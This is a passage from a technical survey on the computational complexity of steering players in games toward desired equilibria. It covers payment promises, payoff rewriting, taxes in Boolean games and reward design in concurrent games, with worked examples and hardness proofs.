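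### Exact implementation is hard too

In the exact version, every desired strategy stays in play, so the organiser does not have to choose which ones survive, but it must still choose which desired strategy will dominate each undesired one. Chen and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for two players by translating another problem into it, that of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points have different colours.

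Each point v is an undesired strategy for both players, and the desired strategies include red, green and blue versions of v. The payoffs are set so that, within a budget of 1, only one of these coloured versions can replace v. The version the organiser chooses determines the point's colour.

Suppose the organiser chooses red for two linked points u and v. When player 1 plays u in red and player 2 plays v in red, each gets 1, but either could get 2 by switching to the undesired strategy for the same point. The organiser must pay each player 1, which exceeds its budget. If the colours differ, both players already get 2 and need no payment. Similar payoffs force the organiser to give each point the same colour for both players. The budget is therefore enough exactly when three colours are enough to colour the network so that linked points differ.

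### Many players with few strategies

These proofs require players with many strategies. When many players have few strategies each, the main difficulty is the size of the input, since a full payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players. A graphical game avoids this growth because its players form a network, and each player's payoff depends only on its own strategy and those of its neighbours. If everyone has two strategies and three neighbours, 16 numbers per player describe the whole game.

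Chen and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for these games, again by a translation from Exact Cover. Each set has a player who can be "in" or "out", and each element has a player who can accept or object. An element player always gets 0 for accepting. For objecting, it gets 0 if exactly one of the three sets that contain the element is in, and 1 otherwise. The organiser wants every element player to accept. The set players get 0 whatever happens, so the organiser can steer them either way with promises it never has to pay. It can make all the element players accept for free exactly when the sets that are in form an exact cover. Chen and colleagues leave open the cases where each player depends on only two others or where the network is a tree.

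If the numbers of players and strategies are small and fixed, the organiser can try every way of assigning a desired strategy to each undesired one to dominate it. Eidenbenz and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind for exact implementation, but Chen and colleagues found a flaw in it. The algorithm ensures that desired strategies dominate undesired ones, but doesn't prevent one desired strategy from dominating another.

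In their example, two players each have a first and a second strategy. Both players get 2 if both play their first, 1 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. The organiser wants to keep both of player 1's strategies and only player 2's first. The algorithm returns no promises and a cost of zero, but this leaves player 1's second strategy dominated. Promising player 1 a payment of 2 if both play their second strategies would stop it being dominated, and would cost nothing because player 2 never plays its second.

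The repaired algorithm makes such promises systematically. It assigns each desired strategy its own combination of the other players' strategies that will never occur, and promises enough there to make that strategy the best reply. Each player must therefore have no more desired strategies than there are such combinations. Chen and colleagues call games that meet this condition "equitable" and prove that the algorithm always finds their cheapest exact implementation. The condition is not necessary, however. The example does not meet it, since player 1 has two desired strategies and player 2 has only one undesired strategy, but the free promise still works.

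The algorithm runs in polynomial time only because the numbers of players and strategies are fixed. A player with five desired and ten undesired strategies has 5¹⁰ possible assignments, or nearly ten million. With two such players, the algorithm has to consider every pair of assignments.

### Is the problem in NP?

Deng and colleagues call it "clear" that k-implementation is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed set of promises quickly. But in 2022 the full version of *Game Implementation* left open whether the problem is in NP. Payments can be any non-negative numbers, so a proof must also show that if a good set of promises exists, there is one that doesn't take too many digits to write down.

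If a game lists every payoff, a checker can verify that suitable payments exist without being given them. It needs only a list of the strategies that are to survive and, for each of the others, a surviving strategy that dominates it and one case where that strategy is strictly better. The remaining conditions on the payments are linear, so a linear programme can determine in polynomial time whether any payments satisfy them. The problem is therefore in NP for these games, at least when only single strategies can dominate. The argument does not extend to graphical games with many players, because the limit on the total payment has to hold for exponentially many combinations of strategies.

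### Settling for a limit on each player's payment

Deng and colleagues also study an organiser who limits the payment to each player instead of the total. This problem is NP-complete too, but it is easier to write as a mixed integer programme, with one 0-or-1 unknown for whether each strategy survives. The organiser can pay every player the full limit in every surviving combination without changing the result, so the programme needs no unknowns for the payments. With n players, the solution costs at most n times as much in total as the cheapest implementation.

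In random two-player games, the gap was much smaller. Deng and colleagues generated 500 games with ten strategies per player and compared a version of their programme with an exhaustive search. When only single strategies could dominate, the programme's promises cost on average 0.8 percent more than those found by the exhaustive search. The programme took less than a tenth of a second with ten strategies per player and about three and a half minutes with 70. The exhaustive search averaged almost ten minutes with nine. Random payoffs are unlikely to contain the interlocking choices of the Exact Cover game, so these times do not contradict the hardness theorems.

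For supermodular games with a fixed number of players, the version with a limit per player can be solved in polynomial time. In these games, each player's strategies have an order, and a higher strategy becomes more attractive when the others choose higher ones. If the desired strategies are consecutive, letting the strategies between two survivors survive too never raises the cost, so the organiser only has to compare unbroken ranges. With ten desired strategies, each player has 55 such ranges, compared with 1,023 possible sets of survivors.

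## How hard is it to rewrite the payoffs so that one outcome is the only equilibrium?

An organiser who makes payment promises can only add to the players' payoffs. The new head of a company can also cut them, for instance by replacing the whole bonus scheme. *The Game Changer Problem* studies an organiser with this power. The players and their actions stay the same, and nobody has private information. The organiser replaces the old payoffs R° with new payoffs R and pays the total size of the changes,

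Σₐ |R(a) − R°(a)|.

Here the organiser pays for every payoff entry it changes, even one for a combination of actions that nobody plays, whereas a promise costs nothing if it never comes due.

If the organiser wants a particular combination of actions to be the new game's only equilibrium, a suitable change to the payoffs is usually easy to find. The problem becomes NP-hard if the organiser controls only some of the payoffs and wants a certain action to appear in an equilibrium, without specifying which equilibrium.

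### Why naming the target makes the problem easy

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the game can be described by a single table of payments from the column player to the row player. The target is a strict equilibrium if each player would lose by deviating alone, so its entry must be larger than every other entry in its column and smaller than every other entry in its row. With 100 rows and 100 columns, the table has 10,000 entries, but the organiser has to satisfy only 198 inequalities.

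These inequalities also rule out any other equilibrium. Suppose there were a second one. In a zero-sum game, combining the row player's strategy from one equilibrium with the column player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. The row player's strategy from the second equilibrium would therefore be a best reply to the column player's target action, but the only best reply to that action is the row player's target action. The same argument applies to the column player, so the two equilibria are the same.

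In other games, a strict equilibrium may not be the only one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lowering the payoff for confessing alone from 0 to −2 made mutual silence an equilibrium, but mutual confession remained one too. Suppose all payoffs must be whole numbers from −3 to 0. The organiser can remove the unwanted equilibrium by also raising the payoff for staying silent while the other confesses from −3 to −1. Silence is then strictly dominant for both prisoners. Each of these two changes moves one payoff per prisoner by 2, so the total change is 8.

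*The Game Changer Problem* requires strict dominance in every game that is not zero-sum, which guarantees a single equilibrium but can cost more than necessary. In the example, the organiser could make silence dominant for the row prisoner only. The column prisoner, knowing that the other will stay silent, would then need only the first change to prefer silence too. This makes mutual silence the only equilibrium, at a cost of 6.

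The paper uses dominance because it is hard to tell whether a general game has only one equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that counting a game's equilibria is #P-hard. The organiser can easily check that the target is an equilibrium, but may be unable to check that it is the only one.

### Choosing payoffs from a finite list

Payoffs often have to come from a short list. A manager may have to grade employees from A to F, and a game of rock-paper-scissors has only wins, ties and losses. An attacker who tampers with payoffs also has reason to stick to the usual values, since strange ones are easy to notice.

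In a zero-sum game with at least two actions per player, the organiser can make a target outcome the only equilibrium if and only if the list of allowed payoffs has at least three values. Three are needed because the target's payoff must lie strictly between two others. They are also enough, since the organiser can put the middle value in the target cell, the lowest in the rest of its column and the highest in the rest of its row. In rock-paper-scissors, where the only payoffs are a loss, a tie and a win, the target must therefore be a tie.

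If the game doesn't have to be zero-sum, two payoff values are enough to make each player's target action strictly dominant. Each player gets the higher value for taking that action and the lower value for taking any other.

The cheapest change in a zero-sum game takes four steps to find:

1. For each cell outside the target's row and column, choose the allowed value closest to the old payoff. The inequalities do not involve these cells.
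2. Pick an allowed value for the target cell.
3. Round every other entry in the target's column to the closest allowed value. If the result is not below the target's value, use the next allowed value below the target's instead. Do the same in the target's row, with "above" in place of "below".
4. Add up the cost, repeat steps 2 and 3 for each allowed value, and keep the cheapest result.

The paper gives an example with allowed values −1, 0, 1 and 2 and these old payoffs:

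| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

Let the target be (top, left). The bottom-right entry stays at 0. The organiser then tries each value for the target:

| Target's value | Bottom left | Top right | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | no allowed value is lower | 2 | impossible |
| 0 | falls from 0 to −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | no allowed value is higher | impossible |

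The organiser can achieve the minimum cost of 1 by either lowering the bottom-left entry to −1 or raising the target's entry to 1. The choice matters to the players, because the row player wins 1 at the target under the second change and nothing under the first.

The algorithm goes through the target's possible values from highest to lowest and updates the cost at each step, which is faster than recalculating every entry for each value. Suppose the other entries in the target's column are 5, 3 and 1, and the allowed values are 0 to 6. If the target's value is 6, no entry has to change. At 5, the first entry has to drop to 4, for a cost of 1. At 4, it has to drop to 3, for a cost of 2. At 3, the first two entries have to drop to 2, for a cost of 3 + 1 = 4. The entries already lowered all have the same value, so the algorithm finds the added cost of lowering them further by multiplying their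 number by the size of the next step.

With |Ω| allowed values and |A| cells, the running time for one target is of order

(|Ω| + |A|) log |Ω|.

An organiser who has not chosen a target can run the algorithm once for each outcome and weigh that outcome's value against its cost. This multiplies the running time by |A|, the number of outcomes, so the total is still polynomial.

For strict dominance with several players, the problem splits into many small ones. For each player and each combination of the others' actions, the organiser only has to make one of that player's payoffs larger than the rest. With three players and ten actions each, there are 300 such problems, each with ten payoffs. The whole problem can therefore be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

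### When payoffs can be any number

If the organiser may use any real numbers as payoffs, there is often no smallest change that works. In the two-by-two example, lowering the bottom-left entry to −0.1 is enough, but so is lowering it only to −0.01, and so on without end. The usual remedy is to require every inequality to hold by at least some small margin ι. Solving a linear programme then finds the smallest change in polynomial time, but that change is only nearly optimal for the original problem. If the payoffs must come from a finite list, the values are already a minimum distance apart, so the organiser can find the exact optimum.

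McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, extend the linear programme to targets that involve chance. Let σ(a) be the probability with which the organiser wants the players to choose the combination a. For every player i and every alternative action aᵢ′, the new payoffs u must satisfy

Σₐ σ(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ ι.

This requires each player to prefer following the plan to committing in advance to any single action. The organiser has already fixed the probabilities σ, so only the payoffs are unknown and every condition is linear in the payoffs. Computing an equilibrium normally means finding σ for given payoffs.

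For some random plans, no payoffs can make obeying strictly better than disobeying. Suppose a traffic light tells one of two drivers to go and the other to stop, and each driver is equally likely to be told to go. A driver who sees "go" knows that the other sees "stop", and vice versa, so suitable payoffs can make obeying strictly better in both cases. But if a separate coin toss determines each driver's instruction, a driver's own instruction reveals nothing about the other's. Going would have to be strictly better than stopping after "go" and strictly worse after "stop", which is impossible because the driver expects the same behaviour from the other driver in both cases. McMahan and colleagues prove that strict obedience is possible exactly when any two different instructions a player might receive imply different probabilities for what the others will do. Comparing each player's instructions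 in pairs is a quick way to check this.

They require the target to be a strict equilibrium but not the only equilibrium, and they rely on the organiser to recommend it publicly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this organiser could stop after the first change and announce that both prisoners should stay silent. But each prisoner would have to trust the other to follow the advice, because mutual confession would still be an equilibrium.

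Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, require the desired outcome to be the only equilibrium of a zero-sum game, even when it involves randomising. Suppose that in matching pennies the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise, and the organiser wants both players to show heads two thirds of the time. Players are only willing to randomise between actions that pay the same on average. If the column player shows heads two thirds of the time, heads pays the row player 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and tails pays −1/3. Lowering the row player's payoff for two heads by 1, to 0, makes both actions pay −1/3, and it makes the column player indifferent too.

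The game is now unfair, because the row player loses 1/3 per round on average. Wu and colleagues therefore let the organiser also choose a range for the game's value, which is the row player's average payoff. For a value of zero, the smallest total change to the payoffs is 1.5, which sets the payoff for two heads to 0.5 and the payoff for two tails to 2.

Uniqueness is harder to express when the target equilibrium is random than when it is a single cell. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, where both players toss fair coins. The same is true if the players swap roles, so that the row player wins when the coins differ. But the average of these two payoff tables contains only zeros, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The tables with a unique random equilibrium therefore do not form a convex set, and no linear programme can describe them exactly. Wu and colleagues solve the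 programme without the uniqueness condition, then make a tiny random change to the payoffs that keeps the target an equilibrium. This almost certainly removes all the other equilibria at little extra cost.

Rewriting the payoffs can make an outcome the only equilibrium only if both players randomise over the same number of actions. If the row player used three actions and the column player two, the row player could shift the three probabilities slightly and still keep the column player indifferent, so there would be more than one equilibrium.

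### Games with several stages

In a Markov game, the players' actions bring them rewards and influence which state, or situation, they face next. McMahan and colleagues assume that the organiser controls the rewards but not how actions change the state, since a government, for example, can change the tolls on a road network more easily than the roads. An action's total value is its immediate reward plus the rewards the player can expect later if everyone follows the target. The target fixes everyone's later behaviour, so this total is linear in the rewards and one linear programme can cover all the stages.

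Redesigning a game one stage at a time, starting from the last, can waste money. Suppose a driver first chooses between road A, which leads to a junction where the driver can stay or leave, and road B, which ends the trip. All rewards are 0. The organiser wants the driver to take road A and then stay, with each choice better than its alternative by 1. At the junction, the organiser can raise the reward for staying by 1 or lower the reward for leaving by 1, at the same cost. Raising the reward for staying also makes road A worth 1 more than road B. If the organiser lowers the reward for leaving instead, they have to pay another 1 to give road A that advantage. If rewards have upper and lower limits, working backwards can even make it seem that no solution exists when there is one.

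Redesigning a Markov game is harder when rewards must come from a finite list. In a single-stage game, once the organiser has set the target cell's value, they can choose the other entries independently. In a Markov game, the appeal of an early action depends on a weighted sum of many later rewards, so choosing which of them to raise resembles the knapsack problem. *The Game Changer Problem* gives an integer programme for zero-sum Markov games with this restriction, but no polynomial-time algorithm.

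The organiser also has more to search for if it does not specify exactly how the players should behave. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) studies organisers who instead want the course of play to satisfy a logical condition.

### Players who have to learn the game

The linear programmes assume that players know the new payoffs and go straight to the equilibrium. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021), players instead repeat the game many times and see only their own losses. Each player uses a no-regret algorithm, so over time their average loss is almost as low as that of the best single action in hindsight. The organiser pays only for changes to the payoffs of action combinations that the players actually choose.

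The organiser can then leave the target's payoffs alone and change the others as much as necessary. Let ℓ be a player's loss at the target, M the number of players and d the number who take their target action. The new loss is

- ℓ − (1 − d/M)ρ for a player who takes the target action, and
- ℓ + (d/M)ρ for a player who does not,

where ρ is small enough to keep all losses within the permitted range. Switching to the target action always reduces a player's loss by (1 − 1/M)ρ, whatever the others do. The organiser needs no linear programme, because this formula gives every entry directly.

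Ma and colleagues test the method on three players who can each volunteer for a common cause. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 10. If somebody does, the others gain 1 each and the volunteers get nothing. The organiser wants everyone to volunteer. In the redesigned game, a player always loses at least 2/3 more by refusing than by volunteering, so no-regret players refuse less and less often. All three volunteered in 60 percent of rounds in a game of 10,000 rounds and in 98 percent in a game of ten million, while the organiser's average cost per round fell from 0.98 to 0.05.

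The formula fails if a player's loss at the target is already at either end of the permitted range. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the target is rock for the row player and paper for the column player, the row player already suffers the worst possible result, so the organiser cannot make the alternatives worse. Ma and colleagues start with a milder result at the target and move it towards the real one slowly enough for the players to keep learning the target actions. At one speed, the players chose rock and paper in 88 percent of ten million rounds.

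This method's changing payoffs include unnatural values such as 0.75. The organiser can replace each one with a random win or loss that has the same average. With this change, the players still chose the target 88 percent of the time. As in mechanism design, the organiser can use a lottery to achieve on average what no single permitted value can.

### When the organiser can fill in only some payoffs

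Brill, Freeman and Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)*, study an organiser with less control. Most of the payoffs are fixed, and the organiser chooses the missing ones from a given set. Brill, in *Computing the Optimal Game*, gives a small zero-sum example:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 or 2 | 3 |

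The column player pays these amounts, so left is always better for them than right. The row player then chooses top if the missing entry is 0 and bottom if it is 2. Left is a necessary equilibrium action because the column player chooses it however the organiser completes the table. Top and bottom are only possible equilibrium actions because the row player's choice depends on the missing entry.

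In larger games, it is NP-hard for the organiser to fill in the missing entries optimally, even if the game is zero-sum. Deciding whether a given action is possible, or whether it is necessary, is already intractable, even when every entry is −1, 0 or 1 and the game treats both players alike. Such a table can record which candidates beat which in one-to-one votes, with gaps for votes not yet held. If a beats b and b beats c, the equilibrium depends on the vote between a and c. If a wins, both players always choose a, but if c wins, the game is rock-paper-scissors and they use all three. With many candidates and gaps, the organiser may have to search through an enormous number of combinations, and Brill and colleagues offer a mixed integer programme for this.

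Brill reports that the problem stays hard even when a missing entry may be any number from −1 to 1, so the short list of values is not the cause. The fixed entries matter more. An organiser who could rewrite the whole table could make the desired action part of a strict equilibrium in a single cell. Fixed entries can prevent this, so that the action appears only in equilibria where the players randomise over several actions. The organiser then has to find both the probabilities and the payoffs, and the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear because they multiply the two together.

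Fixed entries don't cause this difficulty when the organiser has named a target cell, because the organiser can still try each permitted value for that cell and then check every other entry in its row and column separately.

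## How hard is it to set taxes for agents whose goals are logical formulas?

A payoff table becomes too long to write when players make many yes-or-no choices. Boolean games, which Paul Harrenstein and colleagues introduced in 2001, use logical formulas instead. Each player controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal, which is a formula that may also contain other players' variables.

*Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) adds a cost for setting each variable to true or to false, and an organiser who can tax these settings. The organiser knows every player's goal and costs, and its own objective is also a formula. It looks for taxes that make this objective hold either in some Nash equilibrium or in every one. Because players do not randomise, a game may have no equilibrium, so the "every" version also requires that at least one exist.

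### What taxes can and cannot change

Players care first about their goal and only then about their expenses. Let eᵢ be player i's expense, including tax, and let μᵢ be the expense of its most expensive choice. The player's utility is

- 1 + μᵢ − eᵢ if its goal holds, and
- −eᵢ if its goal fails.

Since eᵢ is never more than μᵢ, a player gets at least 1 when its goal holds and at most 0 when it doesn't. A player who can reach its goal will therefore do so, however high the tax. Wooldridge and colleagues give the example of someone whose goal is to stay alive. This assumption suits a rescue robot better than a commuter, who may cancel a trip if the toll is high enough.

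Their first example has two players, who can be called a village and a haulier. The haulier decides whether to use rail and whether to use road. Its goal is "rail or road", while the village's goal is "rail". Rail costs the haulier 10 and road is free, so the haulier uses only road. The organiser, who wants both goals to hold, can put a tax of 11 on road:

| Haulier uses | Village's goal | Haulier's goal | Haulier's utility without the tax | Haulier's utility with the tax |
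| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rail only | holds | holds | 1 | 12 |
| road only | fails | holds | 11 | 11 |
| both | holds | holds | 1 | 1 |
| neither | fails | fails | 0 | 0 |

Only the ranking within each column matters. With the tax, the haulier switches to rail, so it pays no tax but bears the cost of 10. No tax could make the haulier use neither, because it always prefers to reach its goal.

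A player who cannot reach its goal only minimises its expenses, so the organiser can use taxes to get it to make any choice. Wooldridge and colleagues use this to show that taxes can make the objective hold in some equilibrium exactly when there is an outcome where the objective holds and no player whose goal fails could achieve that goal by changing only its own variables. The organiser can then tax every departure from that outcome by more than the player could save. If all settings of the variables cost the same, an arbitrarily small tax is enough.

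In some games, taxes can't achieve even an objective that is always true, because no tax creates an equilibrium. One example is a Boolean version of matching pennies, where whoever loses can win by switching.

### Why the problem lies above NP

The taxes are easy to set once the organiser has found a suitable outcome, but confirming that an outcome is suitable is hard. A player with 30 variables has more than a billion alternative choices, and the organiser must be sure that none of them achieves the player's goal.

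Wooldridge and colleagues prove that checking whether an outcome is an equilibrium is hard even with one player. Take any formula φ, add a new variable z, and let the player's goal be "φ and z". Start with all variables false and all costs zero. The goal fails because z is false, so this outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no assignment satisfies φ. A satisfying assignment quickly disproves an equilibrium, but there is no known short proof that a formula has none. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class co-NP, and checking an equilibrium is among the hardest of them.

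The organiser's question is therefore whether there are taxes and an outcome such that, for every deviation, the deviating player gains nothing. This question is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Wooldridge and colleagues show that the "some equilibrium" problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest at that level. Taxes don't cause this difficulty, since Élise Bonzon and colleagues had already shown that it is just as hard to decide whether a Boolean game without costs or taxes has any equilibrium.

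Finding the cheapest payment promises in ordinary games is NP-hard, and *Game Implementation* attributes the higher complexity level of Boolean games to their connection with satisfiability. The difficulty depends on the game's short description, because if the input listed every outcome, the organiser could test each one against every deviation in polynomial time.

Simpler goals also make the problem easier. Suppose each goal is a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative uses only "and", such as "(a and b) or (not-a and c)". A player can reach such a goal exactly when at least one alternative contradicts neither itself nor the other players' choices. This is quick to check, and the "some equilibrium" problem is then NP-complete.

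### When every equilibrium has to be good

Another of Wooldridge and colleagues' examples works like two drivers choosing a side of the road. Each driver's goal is that both drive on the same side, and the organiser wants both to drive on the right. Both driving on the right is an equilibrium without any taxes, but so is both driving on the left. No tax can remove the second equilibrium, because a driver who switched sides alone would give up their goal. Therefore, no tax can make the organiser's objective hold in every equilibrium.

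Wooldridge and colleagues state that the "every equilibrium" problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete too. It is Σ₂ᵖ-hard because, when the objective is always true, the problem becomes whether taxes can create an equilibrium, which is already Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Their argument that the problem is also in Σ₂ᵖ has a gap. The organiser needs taxes such that, for every outcome that violates the objective, there is a profitable deviation. This condition has the form "there is, for every, there is", which belongs to the third level of the hierarchy, while Σ₂ᵖ is in the second. *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014), which applies these results to voting, lists the problem only as Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The argument does work when each goal is a simpler formula, an "or" of "and" clauses, because the organiser can then find each player's best deviation quickly and the last "there is" is no longer needed.

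Removing bad equilibria can also create a worse one. Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge (2017), in *Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games*, give an example with three players and two bad equilibria, A and B. Only player 1 can leave A without giving up a goal, and only player 2 can leave B without doing so. Both can move only to a third outcome, M. From M, player 1 can only return to A, and player 2 can only return to B. To remove both equilibria, the organiser has to make player 1 prefer M to A and player 2 prefer M to B. But then nobody wants to leave M, so M becomes an equilibrium, and all three players like it less than they liked A or B.

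A set of outcomes is a trap if players can leave it only by giving up a goal they have reached. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that taxes can remove a set of outcomes from the equilibria exactly when every minimal trap inside it contains a cycle of possible moves by at least two players. The organiser can then set taxes that keep these players moving around the cycle. A, B and M form a trap without such a cycle.

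This rule assumes that taxes can depend on the whole outcome. Harrenstein and colleagues leave open what the organiser can achieve by taxing each variable separately, as in the haulier's case, and how hard it is to apply their rule.

### Games that go on forever

Concurrent games model agents, such as robots and servers, that interact for an indefinite time. Such a game has a finite number of states. At each step, all players act at once, and their combined actions determine the next state. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) introduced the problem of subsidising the players of such a game so that their equilibrium behaviour meets a condition. Gutierrez and colleagues later extended this work to social welfare.

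In this model, each state pays each player a whole number, which may be negative. Each player maximises its mean payoff, the long-run average of these payments. A player who receives −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on has a mean payoff of 1/2. Payments during any finite opening phase don't affect the mean payoff.

The organiser writes its objective in one of two languages. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds the operators "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, and these can also express "always" and "eventually". Examples are "the robots never collide" and "every request eventually gets a reply". The simpler language GR(1) allows only objectives of the form

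(GF ψ₁ and … and GF ψₘ) → (GF φ₁ and … and GF φₙ),

where GF means "again and again, forever". For example, an organiser can require that if requests keep arriving, replies keep going out. GR(1) cannot express "the robots never collide". But it can express "collisions eventually stop", by requiring that if collisions recur forever, something impossible does too.

To steer the players, the organiser adds a reward κᵢ(s), a non-negative whole number, to what player i gets in state s. The rewards must fit within a budget β:

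Σᵢ Σₛ κᵢ(s) ≤ β.

Each reward counts toward the budget once, no matter how often the player collects it. Rewards that nobody collects also count, whereas a promised payment costs nothing if it never comes due.

Gutierrez and colleagues illustrate the problem with two robots on a grid three squares wide and two squares high. Each robot shuttles between a pair of opposite corners. Each move lowers a robot's payoff by 1, and reaching the next corner raises it by 3. The shortest trip takes two moves, through either of the two middle squares, so a robot's payoffs alternate between −1 and 2 and average 1/2. The robots are in equilibrium whether they use different middle squares and never meet, or use the same one and collide on every trip.

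An organiser who needs only *some* equilibrium to be free of recurring collisions doesn't have to pay anything. To ensure that *every* equilibrium is free of them, the organiser can add a reward of 1 each time the first robot goes through one middle square and the second robot goes through the other. Each robot then averages 1 on its own route and less on any other.

### How the organiser can check an infinite game

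An infinite game has infinitely many possible deviations, but the organiser can summarise them with one punishment value for each player and state. If a player leaves the agreed path, the others can act together to keep its average payoff as low as possible. The player's punishment value at a state is the highest average payoff it can still secure from there. A path is the result of an equilibrium exactly when no player can ever deviate to a state where its punishment value is higher than its payoff on the path.

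Gutierrez and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for the "some equilibrium" problem:

1. Guess a reward scheme, a threshold payoff for each player, and a plan for punishing each player.
2. Delete every move at which some player could deviate and secure more than its threshold.
3. Look for a remaining path that meets the organiser's objective and pays each player at least its threshold.

With two players, ten states and a budget of 10, there are about 30 million possible reward schemes. But each guess is short, because the best punishment depends only on the current state. If the objective is in GR(1), a linear programme completes the third step in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. Gutierrez and colleagues show that it is NP-complete. A punishment plan is a short proof that no player gains by deviating, and Boolean games have no such proof.

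If the objective is in LTL, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This hardness comes from LTL rather than from the incentives. Even with one player, no payoffs and no budget, deciding whether any path satisfies the formula is already PSPACE-complete.

In the "every equilibrium" version, the problem is to decide whether some reward scheme makes every equilibrium path meet the objective. This requirement raises the complexity for GR(1) from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem remains PSPACE-complete for LTL, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can try the reward schemes one by one and search under each for an equilibrium that violates the objective, reusing the same memory.

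An organiser who wants the cheapest scheme can repeat the yes-or-no question with different budgets, halving the range each time. To confirm that β is the smallest sufficient budget, the organiser must show that β is enough and β − 1 is not. For GR(1), these tasks are somewhat harder than the original question but stay within the polynomial hierarchy. The organiser may also require a minimum social welfare, measured by the players' total payoff or the worst-off player's payoff. This does not change the complexity class for either language or either version.

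### More complicated players and rewards

The problem becomes much harder if the players' own goals are temporal formulas. Even without incentives, deciding whether an LTL condition holds in some equilibrium is then 2EXPTIME-complete. Problems in 2EXPTIME can take time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is more than four billion at n = 5.

*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) studies taxes in games that never end, where players care first about a temporal goal and then about their average costs. Deciding whether taxes can make every equilibrium produce the desired outcome is 2EXPTIME-hard. The paper conjectures that there is no matching upper bound, partly because equilibria in these games may require players to remember an unlimited amount of the past.

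The organiser can also make its rewards depend on the past. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)*, use reward machines, which are finite devices that track play and adjust the rewards. A machine could, for example, reward a robot only on every second visit to a square, which a fixed reward for each square cannot do. In their model, the organiser has its own mean payoff and wants to raise it by more than a given amount.

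Hyland's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), compares fixed and history-dependent incentives. It also covers contracts for an organiser who sees only some of the players' choices, and how agents use their own limited resources to influence each other.

### Changing the goals themselves

Taxes could not create an equilibrium in matching pennies because they left the players' goals unchanged. *Repairing Multi-Player Games* (Almagor, Avni and Kupferman, 2015) lets the organiser edit the goals, at a cost for each change, until the game has an equilibrium.

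In their example, two users each want to get a file from the other. Each can request it from the other user or from a slower repository, but the connection between them carries only one transfer direction at a time. If they ask each other, each picks 0 or 1, and whether the numbers match determines who gets the file. There is no equilibrium, because a user who fails can always succeed by asking the other user and, if necessary, switching numbers. The organiser can create an equilibrium by making the repository count as a success for one user. That user then goes to the repository, the other gets the file from them, and neither gains by changing.

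The difficulty depends on which edits the organiser may make. Suppose each player wants the game to keep returning forever to states marked for that player. Without edits, deciding whether an equilibrium exists takes polynomial time. If the organiser may only add marks, which makes goals easier to reach, the problem still takes polynomial time for a fixed number of players. If the organiser may only remove marks, the problem is NP-complete even for two players.

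Almagor and colleagues prove this by translating the set-cover problem, which is to choose at most k sets that together contain every element. Removing a mark costs 1, and the organiser has a budget of k. At the start, each player picks 0 or 1:

- **If the numbers match**, player 1 chooses one of k + 1 final states, each of which carries player 1's mark.
- **If they differ**, player 2 names an element, and player 1 answers with a set that contains it. The game then stays at that set, which carries player 2's mark.

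The organiser's budget is too small to remove all of player 1's marks, so player 1 can always win by making the numbers match and choosing a state that still has its mark. In any equilibrium, player 1 must therefore win and player 2 must lose. But player 2 could switch its number and name an element. To make this useless, the organiser must remove the marks from enough sets that player 1 can answer any element with an unmarked set. Together these sets contain every element, so the budget is enough exactly when k sets can cover all the elements.

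### Can the organiser rely on a good equilibrium?

Almagor and colleagues require only that one suitable equilibrium exist. They argue that this is realistic for repairs because the organiser can recommend an equilibrium, and players who accept a costly repair are likely to cooperate. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) makes the same assumption for equilibria with a minimum number of winners. The argument is weaker when players prefer different equilibria or do not receive the recommendation, and the organiser then has to make every equilibrium acceptable.

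Requiring a good enough result in every equilibrium can make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in all cases. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) studies a leader who announces a strategy, after which the other players settle into an equilibrium. Simple machines called automata describe which of two infinite plays each player prefers. Deciding whether the leader can get a good enough result in some equilibrium is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether the leader can guarantee one in every equilibrium is undecidable, even with two players.

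The organiser in Gutierrez and colleagues' model avoids this because a budget of whole-number rewards allows only finitely many schemes, whereas a leader has infinitely many strategies. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) lists as an open problem whether any algorithm can solve the leader's problem when players have mean payoffs and several of them respond.

The table compares the two versions of the problem. The rows for rewards apply with or without a minimum level of welfare.

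| Game and the organiser's means of influence | Language | Some equilibrium | Every equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean game with taxes, each player's goal an "or" of "and"s | ordinary logic | NP-complete | in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Boolean game with taxes, any goals | ordinary logic | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard; stated to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
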